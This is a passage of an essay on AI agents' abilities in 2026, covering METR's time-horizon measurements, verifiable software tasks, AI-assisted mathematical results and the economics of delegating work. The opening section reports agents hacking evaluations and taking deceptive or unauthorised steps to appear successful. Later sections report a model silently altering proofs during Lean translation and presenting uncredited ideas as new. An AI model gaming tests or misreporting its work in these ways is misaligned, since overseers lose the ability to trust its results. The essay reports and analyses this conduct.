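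METR usually flags suspicious runs using AI models, keyword searches and manual inspection, and several people then decide whether to change the score. Evaluators can treat a cheating run in at least three ways. They can count it as a failure, because the agent did not do the task. They can leave it out, because the agent might have succeeded honestly if it had tried. Or they can count it as a success, which measures the agent's ability to get the score by any means.

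Suppose an agent attempts a task ten times, succeeding honestly in four runs, failing honestly in three and cheating in three. Its success rate is 40% if the cheating runs count as failures, 57% if they are left out, and 70% if they count as successes. This choice affects the horizon far more than the success rate. On a curve as flat as METR's original one for Opus 4.5, shifting the whole curve enough to raise a 40% success rate to 70% doubles the horizon about three times, so the same ten runs could support a horizon of two hours or 16 hours.

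Sol was not the only agent to do this. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, notes that agents had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated in some of their apparently successful runs on long tasks. When a task was hard, agents routinely took deceptive or unauthorised steps to finish it or appear to have finished it.

An agent that finds and exploits a loophole nobody told it about arguably meets the working definition of cleverness, though it may just be repeating a trick that training rewarded. In either case, a high score obtained this way doesn't show that the agent can do the task, so the longest horizons are the least trustworthy.

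### Easy to verify, with few new ideas

In 2026 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed that agents do best at software engineering tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and don't need much novel ideation, which he called ESNI tasks. Translating a program into another programming language without changing its behaviour is a good example, but deciding which program a company should build is not, since no test can immediately confirm the answer.

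MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, consists of large tasks of nearly this kind. The agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. The new program is correct if it gives the same output as the original for the same input. METR reports that agents can complete some MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks.

That is well beyond the horizons in METR's own suite, and METR has suggested two reasons. MirrorCode gives the agent a precise specification to check its work against, and AI companies may already be training models on similar tasks. MirrorCode still requires more than translation, because the agent doesn't have the source code and must decide how to organise the program and which algorithms to use. Textbook choices are enough, but the agent has to make many of them and keep them consistent.

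METR reached a broader version of this conclusion in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of models that companies were using internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information about how staff used them. METR combined this information with results from six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own systems to working out how to mimic sunlight.

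When progress was easy to verify, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. METR names three such areas: rebuilding existing software, finding security vulnerabilities and optimising programs. Agents were significantly weaker when they needed strategic judgment, stealth or an understanding of how an opponent would react.

Cheap checking helps an agent in two separate ways, and the less obvious one matters more. The obvious way is that someone can run the agent again when it fails. If an attempt costs a and a check costs c, and a share p of attempts succeed, the average cost of one verified result is

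cost per verified result = (a + c) / p

If an attempt costs $50, an automatic test costs $1 and half of attempts succeed, a verified result costs $102 on average. If an engineer instead spends a day on each check, at $800, it costs $1,700. *METR Time Horizons* prompted discussion of the same point, that users need a high success rate mostly when success is hard to verify or failure is expensive. For other tasks, the 50% horizon may be the more useful figure.

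Retries help only up to a point, however, because an agent tends to fail the same tasks every time. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds in half of its attempts at the mixed tasks, its overall success rate is 50% with one attempt per task and at most 67% with unlimited retries.

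The second way is for an agent to check its work as it goes. An agent that gets each of 1,000 steps right 99% of the time, and can't see its mistakes, has about one chance in 23,000 of finishing without an error. If a test catches each mistake immediately and the agent can try again, it finishes after about 1,010 steps on average, because the test turns one long task into a thousand short ones. This is how an agent with a horizon of hours on METR's suite can still finish a weeks-long project.

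### Porting Bun

One real project of this type is the port of Bun. Bun runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, outside a browser. In 2026 AI agents ported it to another programming language, a job of 535,496 lines that took 11 days. An engineer porting 500 lines per working day would need more than four years.

Bun's developers had already done most of what is usually hard about writing software. They had decided which features the program should have, how it should store its data, which algorithms it should use and how it should handle errors. They had presumably found many of these answers by trial and error. An agent porting a file could read the old version to see what the new one had to do, including odd special cases that no design document would mention.

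Each test ran part of the program and compared the result with the right answer, so an agent could find out within minutes whether its version worked and roughly where it had gone wrong. The original program also had natural divisions, so agents could port its parts separately, and failing tests would show where the parts didn't fit together.

The agents still had some problems to solve. Two programming languages rarely have exactly the same rules, so a literal translation will fail in places. For example, one language may forbid a way of handling memory that is safe in the other, and the agent then has to find another way to get the same behaviour. Programmers know many standard methods for doing this, but choosing among them in a program of 535,496 lines takes some judgment. A port can also pass every test and still be slow, hard to maintain or wrong in a case that nobody thought to test.

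This is one of the longest projects agents have completed, measured by how long it would take a human, yet it required very few decisions about what to build. The March objector could fairly cite it as an example of work that needs "no real cleverness". But that description would then have to include four years of a competent engineer's work on such a program, which few people would call mindless.

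### Work that no test can grade

METR's newest results extend the comparison to tasks that need judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evidence on the abilities of public models in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks than the old suite, and some abilities were still growing exponentially.

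In one of the new tasks, models designed evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the magazine that the models' weakness on open-ended tasks did not surprise him and that he welcomed the attempt to measure it.

Designing a useful evaluation probably takes a new idea as well as judgment, so the models' failure at it could have several explanations. Grading an argument doesn't obviously take a new idea. Models were trained on a great deal of philosophy, including criticism of arguments, but still graded less well than people did. This failure seems to come from difficulty judging quality without an external test.

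Results from inside AI companies are similar. In November 2026 the writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark forecasts with figures that Google and OpenAI had released about their staff's use of agents. At Google, agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes. At OpenAI, the figure was about 16 minutes after Naam adjusted for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

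Familiarity with the code explains part of this gap. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its staff to do the same jobs, and company researchers presumably know their own code. Dividing OpenAI's factor of 33 by 5 to 18 leaves a factor of about two to seven. Naam attributes the rest largely to the messiness of real work, and says OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

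The growth figure is less convincing than the level. Staff choose what to give an agent, and they may choose harder tasks of the same length as agents improve. The success rate at each length could then stay flat even though the agents got better. Giving each new model the same set of real tasks would avoid this problem. Even so, nine or 16 minutes is far shorter than the weeks in MirrorCode, and both figures describe software-related work by capable models in the same year.

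OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, drew similar complaints. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a model that solves extremely hard problems and is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one writer's judgment, based largely on users' reactions, but one might expect this behavior from a model whose training rewarded passing checks.

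### Checking, novelty or practice

At least three explanations fit most of this pattern. Agents may need easy checks to correct their mistakes. They may lack new ideas, which most checkable projects don't need. Or they may simply be good at what companies train them to do, and companies train them on checkable tasks because reinforcement learning needs a score.

The March objection is right if novelty is what limits agents. If the limit is checking, agents may be inventive wherever a test can confirm the result but unreliable elsewhere, including in much of research. If the limit is practice, the weakness should shrink as companies find ways to train agents on other kinds of work, for instance by paying experts to grade it.

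In 2026, one researcher tried to separate such explanations using METR's tasks and agent transcripts. The researcher had GPT-5.4 enter each HCAST and RE-Bench task environment and rate the task on about 25 properties, including whether the agent could easily check its score, whether known approaches would be enough, whether the task resembled common training tasks and whether it fitted Greenblatt's description. For each task, the researcher then compared the average success rate of four models (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex) with the rate predicted from the task's length. If easy checking helped, the models should have succeeded more often than predicted on tasks where they could easily check their score.

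The result was almost entirely negative. The three properties the researcher had named in advance as most promising all had small effects, one of them in the wrong direction. Among the wider set, only "known approaches are enough" had a significant effect in the expected direction, and it was barely significant, on one of three measures. This is slight evidence that novelty matters, far too weak to settle the question.

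The researcher still believed that the unevenness was real, and blamed the null result mainly on the method and the suite. The suite's automatically scored tasks leave out the hard-to-check work where agents seem weakest, so comparing only those tasks could hide the unevenness. GPT-5.4 also had to rate novelty without seeing a solution, which is difficult even for a person.

Errors in the human timings could well be large enough to hide a modest effect of easy checking too. METR estimated in a March note that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. On Opus 4.5's original curve, a recorded time of three times the true length would lower a predicted success rate of 66% to 50%.

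Comparing tasks from different sources gives a clearer picture, although no one has measured them on a common scale:

| | Cheap to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Mostly known methods** | Porting Bun, rebuilding programs in MirrorCode: agents complete weeks of work or more | Grading philosophical arguments: agents do worse than people |
| **More room for new ideas** | Finding vulnerabilities, optimising programs: agents complete days or weeks of work | Designing AI evaluations: METR judged none useful |

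The columns differ more than the rows, which suggests that difficulty in checking results limits agents more than the need for new ideas. The lower left cell is the weakest evidence for this, because many vulnerabilities and optimisations follow familiar patterns, and an agent can often find one by trying every pattern. GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 also suggest that novelty isn't the only limit, at least for ideas a person can find within minutes.

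None of this shows whether agents succeed because they can check their work or because they have practised similar tasks, since the tasks in the left-hand column are also the easiest for companies to train on. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by giving agents the same MirrorCode program and varying only how they can check their work. Some agents could run the original as often as they liked, some could run it only 20 times, and others would get a complete written description but no program to compare with. If the success rate fell sharply without comparisons, it would mean that agents need checks during the work, however much they have practised.

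To test the role of practice, one could invent a programming language, supply a manual and a full set of tests, and have agents port a program to it. The results would be as easy to check as in Bun's case and the methods nearly as familiar, but no model would have trained on the language. If agents did much worse than they do with an established language of similar difficulty, that would suggest practice matters. A small drop would be harder to interpret, because skill in older languages carries over.

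Novelty is the hardest to vary, because the experimenter has to know that a solution exists while the model doesn't know the method. Companies and research groups have unpublished algorithms that meet both conditions. A suitable task would give the agent a performance target that only the unpublished method is known to reach, an automatic test, and enough computing power to try thousands of ideas but too little to succeed by blind search. An agent that regularly met such targets would be finding its own methods that outperform the published ones.

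## 2026: whether AI systems have begun to have new ideas

Testing AI systems on open problems in mathematics comes close to that experiment. Nobody has published a solution, so a model can't have learned one in training, and a proof is usually far easier to check than to find. In 2026 AI systems settled several problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Specialists have studied three of these results closely enough to say where most of their ingredients came from.

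### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of dots can be exactly one unit apart if n dots are drawn on a flat sheet. A row of dots spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because most dots have four neighbours and each pair contains two dots.

Erdős did better by picking a longer distance within the grid. Two dots in the grid are √65 apart when the squares of the steps across and up between them add to 65. Since 65 is both 1 + 64 and 16 + 49, a dot far from the edge has 16 partners at that distance instead of 4. The whole grid can then be shrunk until √65 becomes one unit. A distance of √1105 gives 32 partners. But longer distances need larger grids, and the number of partners grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do fundamentally better,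 and by 1995 he was offering $500 for a proof or disproof.

An internal OpenAI model proved him wrong in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) describes it as a general-purpose reasoning model that researchers were testing on a collection of Erdős problems. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, they asked the model whether Erdős was right, so the question apparently didn't reveal that the conjecture was false. For infinitely many values of n, the model's arrangements contain at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, has since shown that δ can be 0.014. At that rate, multiplying the number of dots by 10^100 gives each dot about 25 times as many partners on average.

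The model's construction starts in a space of many dimensions and then flattens it. Erdős's grid consists of the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Number theorists also study more complicated systems, called number fields, whose whole numbers form a grid in a space made of f separate planes. Some steps in that grid have length exactly 1 in every plane, so they keep that length when one projects everything onto a single plane. With f planes, the construction has at most A^f dots and at least B^f pairs, for fixed numbers A and B. If B is larger than A, then

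number of pairs ≥ (number of dots)^(log B / log A)

and the exponent stays above 1 however large f becomes. The hard part is finding number fields that keep B above A as f grows. An established theory by Golod and Shafarevich supplies them.

Nine mathematicians checked and shortened the proof. Their paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), traces most of the ingredients to earlier papers. The new step was to let the number of dimensions grow. Arul Shankar explains that Erdős kept one number system and used more and more prime numbers, whereas the model kept the same primes and changed the number system. He concludes that current models can have "original ingenious ideas".

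Experts had reasons not to try this. Sawin points out that Erdős's method gives the same bound in every fixed number system of the relevant kind, so nothing suggests that a sequence of them would help. Jacob Tsimerman had once looked for a counterexample and considered letting the dimension grow, but such constructions are hard to control and often fail. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same group of experts would have found the counterexample if someone had assembled them to look for one. Nobody had a reason to assemble them, since nearly everyone believed the conjecture.

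Timothy Gowers suggested measuring the size of the idea by counting the hints an expert would need to reconstruct the proof. An expert who lacks a hint of k bits, or yes-or-no choices, can try all 2^k possibilities, so a 10-bit hint saves about a thousand attempts and a 40-bit hint about a trillion. This is close to measuring cleverness by the amount of searching it replaces. Here the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's grid, and to raise the dimension while keeping the primes small. Gowers guessed that the list would be fairly short, and shorter than the one for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's celebrated solution of a related problem. He called this wild speculation, and added that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation.

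A later experiment fits his guess. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system in which many copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro explore a problem and pass on their partial results and failures. Its developers, who already knew that a counterexample existed, gave it the unit distance problem with internet access off. After 15 rounds it had written a 22-page draft that, by their own assessment, reached the central approach of OpenAI's proof. If the draft is sound, a commercial model can reach the idea when many copies of it work persistently and build on each other's results.

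Other mathematicians have also used the idea. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists five later papers that the idea inspired, including one that disproves another well-known conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes a few numbers and returns as many new ones, using only addition and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks volume near each point. Where the determinant isn't zero, the map is reversible near that point, because no two inputs close to it give the same output. The Jacobian conjecture is that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map is reversible, so no two inputs anywhere give the same output.

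On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced a counterexample that he had found with the AI model Claude Fable 5. It turns the numbers x, y and z into these three:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by hand. For example, the last formula gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 for the second input.

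Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the counterexample with the proof-checking program Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. Others posted checks in Lean on the day of the announcement. Alpöge credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude with work leading to the map. The conjecture is still open for maps of two numbers.

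Blind search almost certainly could not have found this map. Terence Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, that for a general map of this size, about 1,300 coefficients in the determinant would have to be zero at once. Each of the map's three polynomials has at most 120 coefficients to adjust.

Tao also gives an explanation that other mathematicians had worked out after seeing the example. A cubic polynomial with roots 1, 2 and 3 factors into a linear and a quadratic polynomial in three ways, depending on which root goes into the linear factor. Multiplying the factors is therefore a three-to-one map. But if both factors change very slightly, one can still tell from the product which root belongs to the linear factor, as long as the roots are distinct. So one can undo the map locally but not globally, which is what a counterexample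 needs.

This map has too many variables, and its natural domain isn't ordinary space. Tao shows that one kind of three-dimensional slice is equivalent to ordinary space, though not obviously so. He doesn't have a fully satisfying geometric explanation for this.

The explanation came afterwards, so it doesn't show that Claude took this route. Claude may have narrowed the search another way, such as by trying only maps with a lot of symmetry. It's also unclear from the credit line how much Alpöge contributed between the question and the answer. The result is excellent evidence that someone or something did better than brute force, but weaker evidence of the method used.

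### The non-sofic group

A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the shuffles of a deck of cards. Many groups are infinite, and mathematicians want to know how well shuffles of a finite deck can approximate them.

A group is "sofic" if shuffles of a deck of cards can imitate every finite part of its table, which lists how its elements combine, as accurately as one likes. The whole numbers under addition are an easy example. Let the number 3 stand for moving every card in a million-card deck down three places, with cards that fall off the bottom returning to the top. Moving the cards by 3 and then by 5 is the same as moving them by 8, so these shuffles reproduce any small part of the addition table. Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea in 1999, and for more than 25 years nobody found a group that wasn't sofic.

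On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published such a group, one of ten results by an internal version of its Astra model. The tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000. People prepared the manuscripts with the model, which then translated each argument into Lean. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the Lean versions contain no unproven steps.

The Alfréd Rényi Institute of Mathematics (2026), where one of the mathematicians behind the earlier work is a researcher, explains what Astra added to it. Gábor Kun had shown that finite approximations of certain rigid groups break up into separate, very well-connected pieces after a negligible change. Kun and Andreas Thom had shown that if a good approximation consists of a single such piece, groups that commute with the rigid one must also have good finite approximations. Astra found a way to match the pieces and extract one approximation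 to which the Kun–Thom theorem applies. It then chose a commuting group that has no good finite approximations, which gives a contradiction.

Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, was at first stunned by the result. He told Scientific American that it looked less novel once he read it as he would a person's work, because the key step joined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019 (*OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*). Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the proof "creative and at the same time elementary". These judgments are compatible, because Kun and Thom supplied the two main tools and Astra supplied a short but real step between them.

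Specialists might also have settled the question fairly soon without Astra. Fournier-Facio notes in *A torsion-free non-sofic group* (2026) that a related theorem by Vadim Alekseev and Thom had been circulating for a month before it appeared on 7 August. The same day, Kun and Thom published a more robust construction that used both that theorem and part of Astra's proof. Fournier-Facio then built another example.

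OpenAI had announced that none of the ten problems had seen progress on the main result for a decade, and later corrected this. More seriously, Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said the central argument of the result on packing spheres in many dimensions came from a 2016 paper of his, which the manuscript did not credit. A model can present an idea from its training data as new, and verifying the proof in Lean does not detect this.

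### Navier–Stokes and the flood of manuscripts

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million to anyone who settles whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. OpenAI announced that such a breakdown is possible in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026.

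Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* gives OpenAI's account of the work. About 10,000 agents worked at the same time and reached a solution after 88 hours. The Lean version took another 17 hours. If all the agents ran for the full 88 hours, they worked a combined 880,000 hours, or about a century. Their solution is a vortex that spirals inwards and speeds up as it shrinks, while a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

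The Lean code supports the theorem, but it doesn't match the written proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the two. One lemma requires control of four extra derivatives of a function in the written proof but five in the Lean code. Elsewhere the two establish different bounds by different arguments. The three mathematicians don't claim that the written proof is wrong. They argue that a mistake in it could go unnoticed, because the model translating it into Lean may correct the argument without reporting the change. When they gave Astra a deliberately faulty proof about a cubic polynomial and asked for a Lean version, it returned a correct proof with different factors.

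Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reported in November that OpenAI had responded by saying its models may have found two distinct proofs. The origin of the ideas is also in dispute. Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* describes rumours among mathematicians about where the proof came from, and OpenAI's denial of all the allegations. On the latest evidence, the theorem is very probably true, but the written proof still needs ordinary peer review, and it is too early to credit the model with the idea.

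On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model. Many come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI has warned that results without them could contain errors. The number of manuscripts is weak evidence of new ideas, because specialists still have to decide which results are interesting, and reviewing so many will take a long time.

A third announcement, on 26 October, was that OpenAI's model had proved that Yang–Mills theory rests on sound mathematics. Physicists use the theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and proving this is half of another Millennium Prize problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists said it was satisfied on 10 November, after checking that the Lean code, about a million lines long, addressed the right problem. The committee doesn't claim to fully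 understand the written proof, which is 1,147 pages long and was still unpublished then.

The proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped formulate the official problem, said that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". If he is right, the main obstacle was the amount of difficult work, and the model contributed mostly by working long enough to complete it. Witten still called the result a very important milestone.

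### Fixed lists and fixed budgets

Announcements leave out the problems a model failed to solve. Wood made this point about the unit distance result, and tests with a fixed list of problems address this objection.

FrontierMath Tier 4, from the research group Epoch AI, is a set of research-level math problems whose writers already know the answers. The best model solved about 5% of them when the test launched in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch declared the test saturated. So Astra can solve almost any problem of this difficulty that a mathematician has already solved.

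*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tests AI systems on problems that nobody has solved. Thomas Bloom, who runs the main catalogue of Erdős problems, picked 68 for their interest and difficulty from the 652 still open in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, by itself, for at most $300. Astra, one of the five systems tested, solved two problems (3%), and has reportedly solved five across all attempts.

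The whole run could cost at most 68 × $300 = $20,400, or $10,200 per solution. OpenAI's ten results from August cost about $200 each. Much of this fiftyfold difference is probably due to how the problems were selected, since OpenAI's figure covers only problems that Astra solved, while Bloom chose hard problems that people and machines had already failed to solve. A 3% success rate is low for a benchmark, but few mathematicians could match it on these problems.

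### What has sped up

If AI systems were having many useful ideas, discoveries overall should be coming faster. In August 2026 METR used AI agents to gather and analyse public records from three fields, to see whether the pace had changed since January. METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

| Field | Change in 2026 | METR's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Software vulnerabilities | In cURL, from 9 in all of 2025 to 36 by late June; in OpenSSL, from 6 to 39 by early August | Sharp acceleration |
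| Mathematics | AI helped to solve three problems from long-standing lists; monthly preprints in combinatorics rose from 377 in January to 743 in July | Probable acceleration, hard to measure |
| Algorithm optimisation | No clear change of pace in any of seven records | No clear acceleration |

Many of the new vulnerabilities are minor. Of the 15 cURL flaws that METR could link to AI, 12 had the lowest severity rating. The number of flaws that attackers are known to exploit has also grown much more slowly than the number of reported flaws, though the count of exploited flaws can lag.

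Agents have set records in individual optimisation contests, including one for training a small image classifier, but the overall trends have not changed. This makes the third row surprising, because improvements to an algorithm can be measured by its speed or score, which should suit agents very well. Nearly all the recent strength gains of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, have come without any credited help from a language model. People found every improvement to the best theoretical bound on the number of operations needed to multiply large matrices.

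METR's researchers find this somewhat puzzling. They suggest that people may have spent far more on finding vulnerabilities, that models may be better suited to some fields than others, or that AI companies may be keeping their improvements secret. Programmers may also have already searched these algorithms hard, often with automated tools, and left few easy gains. That would also explain why mathematics did better. Nearly everyone working on the unit distance problem was trying to prove the conjecture, so few had looked for a counterexample, whereas programmers have already tried the obvious ways to make a chess engine stronger.

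METR also collected examples of prompts that contain little expertise. An Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician obtained a result related to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, by asking Claude to "take a real stab" at it. OpenAI told GPT-5.6 Sol not to give up on a 50-year-old problem in graph theory, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. Such prompts encourage the model to persist but give it no mathematical help. METR notes that expertise can still contribute without appearing in the prompt, through the choice of problem, the training or the checking of the answer.

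### Research without a clear target

AI agents have done less well when they also have to decide what would count as a result. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting studies.

Two cases is a very small sample, and people who have already answered a question may judge other approaches harshly. But the failure resembles METR's finding that agents couldn't design a useful evaluation. Both times, the agents could do the technical work but did not choose work that an expert would value.

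Claimed AI discoveries outside mathematics have also looked smaller on closer inspection. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic describes apparent discoveries in which the model had in fact carried out a human's approach. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Claude may still have contributed something, but outsiders cannot tell how much without seeing exactly what the group told it.

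### New ideas, wide search or old methods recombined

Each of these explanations fits some of the cases. Most of the software vulnerabilities are the clearest examples of a wide search whose results can be checked. A program has many places where a familiar kind of mistake could occur, an agent can inspect them all, and a working attack confirms that a vulnerability is real. According to Witten, the Yang–Mills proof mostly completes a known programme through unusually patient work.

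The non-sofic group is a recombination, but that term also covers the output of a script that joins definitions at random. Astra instead selected two relevant theorems from an enormous literature, found that they could not be combined directly, and supplied the missing step. Mathematicians routinely publish steps of that size and regard them as ideas.

The unit distance proof is the strongest candidate for a new idea. Its ingredients were old, and Gowers may be right that a few hints would have led an expert to it. But nobody gave the model those hints, and experts who had considered something similar had good reasons to stop. The approach also proved useful on other problems. The proof meets the working definition of cleverness, except that a determined search through strategies might have found it at an affordable cost. Even trying each strategy takes mathematical skill, though, so such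 a search would look much like what mathematicians do.

The Jacobian counterexample is harder to classify. Tao's count of equations rules out blind search, but without a record of how Claude and Alpöge arrived at the map, we can't tell whether Claude saw the structure that mathematicians later found in it. For Navier–Stokes, all three explanations remain open because the origin is disputed and the two proofs don't match.

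None of these cases includes a new theory. Bloom thought some specialists might be a little disappointed that the unit distance result brought no powerful new geometric tools, which a proof of the conjecture would probably have required. Daniel Litt, another of the nine mathematicians, says it is unusual for a well-known open problem to be solved by a clever argument instead of new theory. He suspects that more such problems exist than people thought, and that models are about to find them.

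### What the sceptics now say

Wyeth, who claimed in early 2025 that language models had produced no new insight in any science, also wrote *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a post he later marked as apparently wrong. In the comments that year, he listed novel insights from models first among the things that would change his mind, and added that METR's results would also move him if they held up. He has since had evidence of both kinds. In his one-line edit to the post, he didn't say whether he now expects language models to reach AGI.

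METR's August note treats Patel's question about missing discoveries as a description of the previous year. Other doubts now concern credit and harder problems. Fournier-Facio accepts that OpenAI is "fully participating in high-level research" and wants the company to meet the field's standards of credit. Witten guesses, "[a]t the risk of possibly sounding foolish", that a model will not soon solve the other half of the Yang–Mills problem, for which he believes there is no earlier work like Balaban's to build on.

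Gowers was relieved in May that the model had found a counterexample rather than a proof, because a proof would probably have required a major new idea. He could still imagine that models are limited to problems whose solutions need few hints. But he saw no clear sign of this limit in the model's reasoning, and he bet that AI would soon solve many problems that mathematicians would struggle to dismiss as easier than they had seemed.

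## 2025 to 2026: what agents' work has been worth, and what that says about intelligence

The objector of March 2025 accepted that improvement at long routine tasks looked valuable. Most paid work is more like porting a program than disproving an Erdős conjecture, so agents could earn a lot of money without having a new idea. Many people still treat income as a sign of intelligence, and some definitions of AGI depend on earnings.

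### When delegating pays

An employer pays for an engineer's time because it is scarce, whether or not the work includes a new idea. An agent that does the same work saves roughly the engineer's wage. But the employer also has to pay for the agent and for checking its work, and a person may have to do the job anyway if the agent fails.

Suppose a task would cost W for a person to do. An agent costs c and succeeds with probability p, and checking its work costs v. If a person redoes the whole task whenever the agent fails, delegating saves money on average when

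pW > c + v

Suppose an agent costs $20 to attempt a task that would take an engineer a day, at a cost of $800, and it succeeds half the time. It saves $400 in wages on average. If checking its work costs $50, because an automatic test does most of the checking, the employer gains an average of $330 per task. If an engineer has to spend most of a day checking, at a cost of $700, the employer loses an average of $320. Cheaper checking can therefore turn a loss into a gain without the agent becoming any more intelligent.

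The cost of checking also determines how often the agent has to succeed. Delegating breaks even at a success rate of about 9% with the $50 check and 90% with the $700 check. Even an unreliable agent can therefore be worth using on Greenblatt's ESNI tasks.

More attempts don't make a task profitable if a single attempt loses money on average. If the agent gets up to three independent attempts, the average gain in the first case grows from $330 to about $578, and the average loss in the second grows from $320 to $560. In practice, retries would change these figures less, because agents tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly.

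An employer could also skip the check. That saves $780 at first, but half the time the work is wrong and someone finds out later. If the only consequence is redoing the task for $800, the employer still gains $380 on average. If each failure costs $5,000, the employer loses $1,720 on average. Skipping the check makes sense for a draft that someone will read anyway, but not for a payroll system.

The value of a task can fall as agents make it cheaper. Upwork (2026), an online marketplace for freelance work, reports that new contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year while earnings per contract fell by 13%, which implies that total spending rose by about 65%. Freelancers doing more complex work with AI earned 45% more than the year before. Upwork sells access to human freelancers, so it has an interest in saying that human judgment commands a premium, but the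 figures for simple work are consistent with a rapid growth in supply.

### Tests made from paid work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested models on professional work from 44 mostly digital occupations, whose workers earn about $3 trillion a year in the United States. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and the tasks take an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of them, other professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which.

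The best model in the paper, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 74% by February 2026.

Each comparison took the graders over an hour. If a customer could check the work in one hour, the delegation rule would give an average saving of 0.476 × 7 − 1 = 2.3 hours per task with Opus 4.1, and 4.2 hours with GPT-5.2 Pro, before paying for the models. These estimates are probably too high. The graders had an expert's version to compare with, which a customer wouldn't have. The prompts also contained all the necessary context, and models did worse when the researchers gave them less. In an office, someone has to work out what the task is and write it down, which reduces the time saved.

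Of the four models that the researchers examined most closely, three lost mainly because they hadn't followed the instructions, and GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. These failures had little to do with missing ideas. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its work carefully and look at images of its finished files, the share of its PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

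Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, introduced a much harder benchmark, the Remote Labor Index (RLI). It uses 240 real projects from Upwork freelancers, including 3D product models, architectural plans, animations and web apps. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the projects cost their clients about $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. Half of them took a professional more than 11.5 hours. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the professional's.

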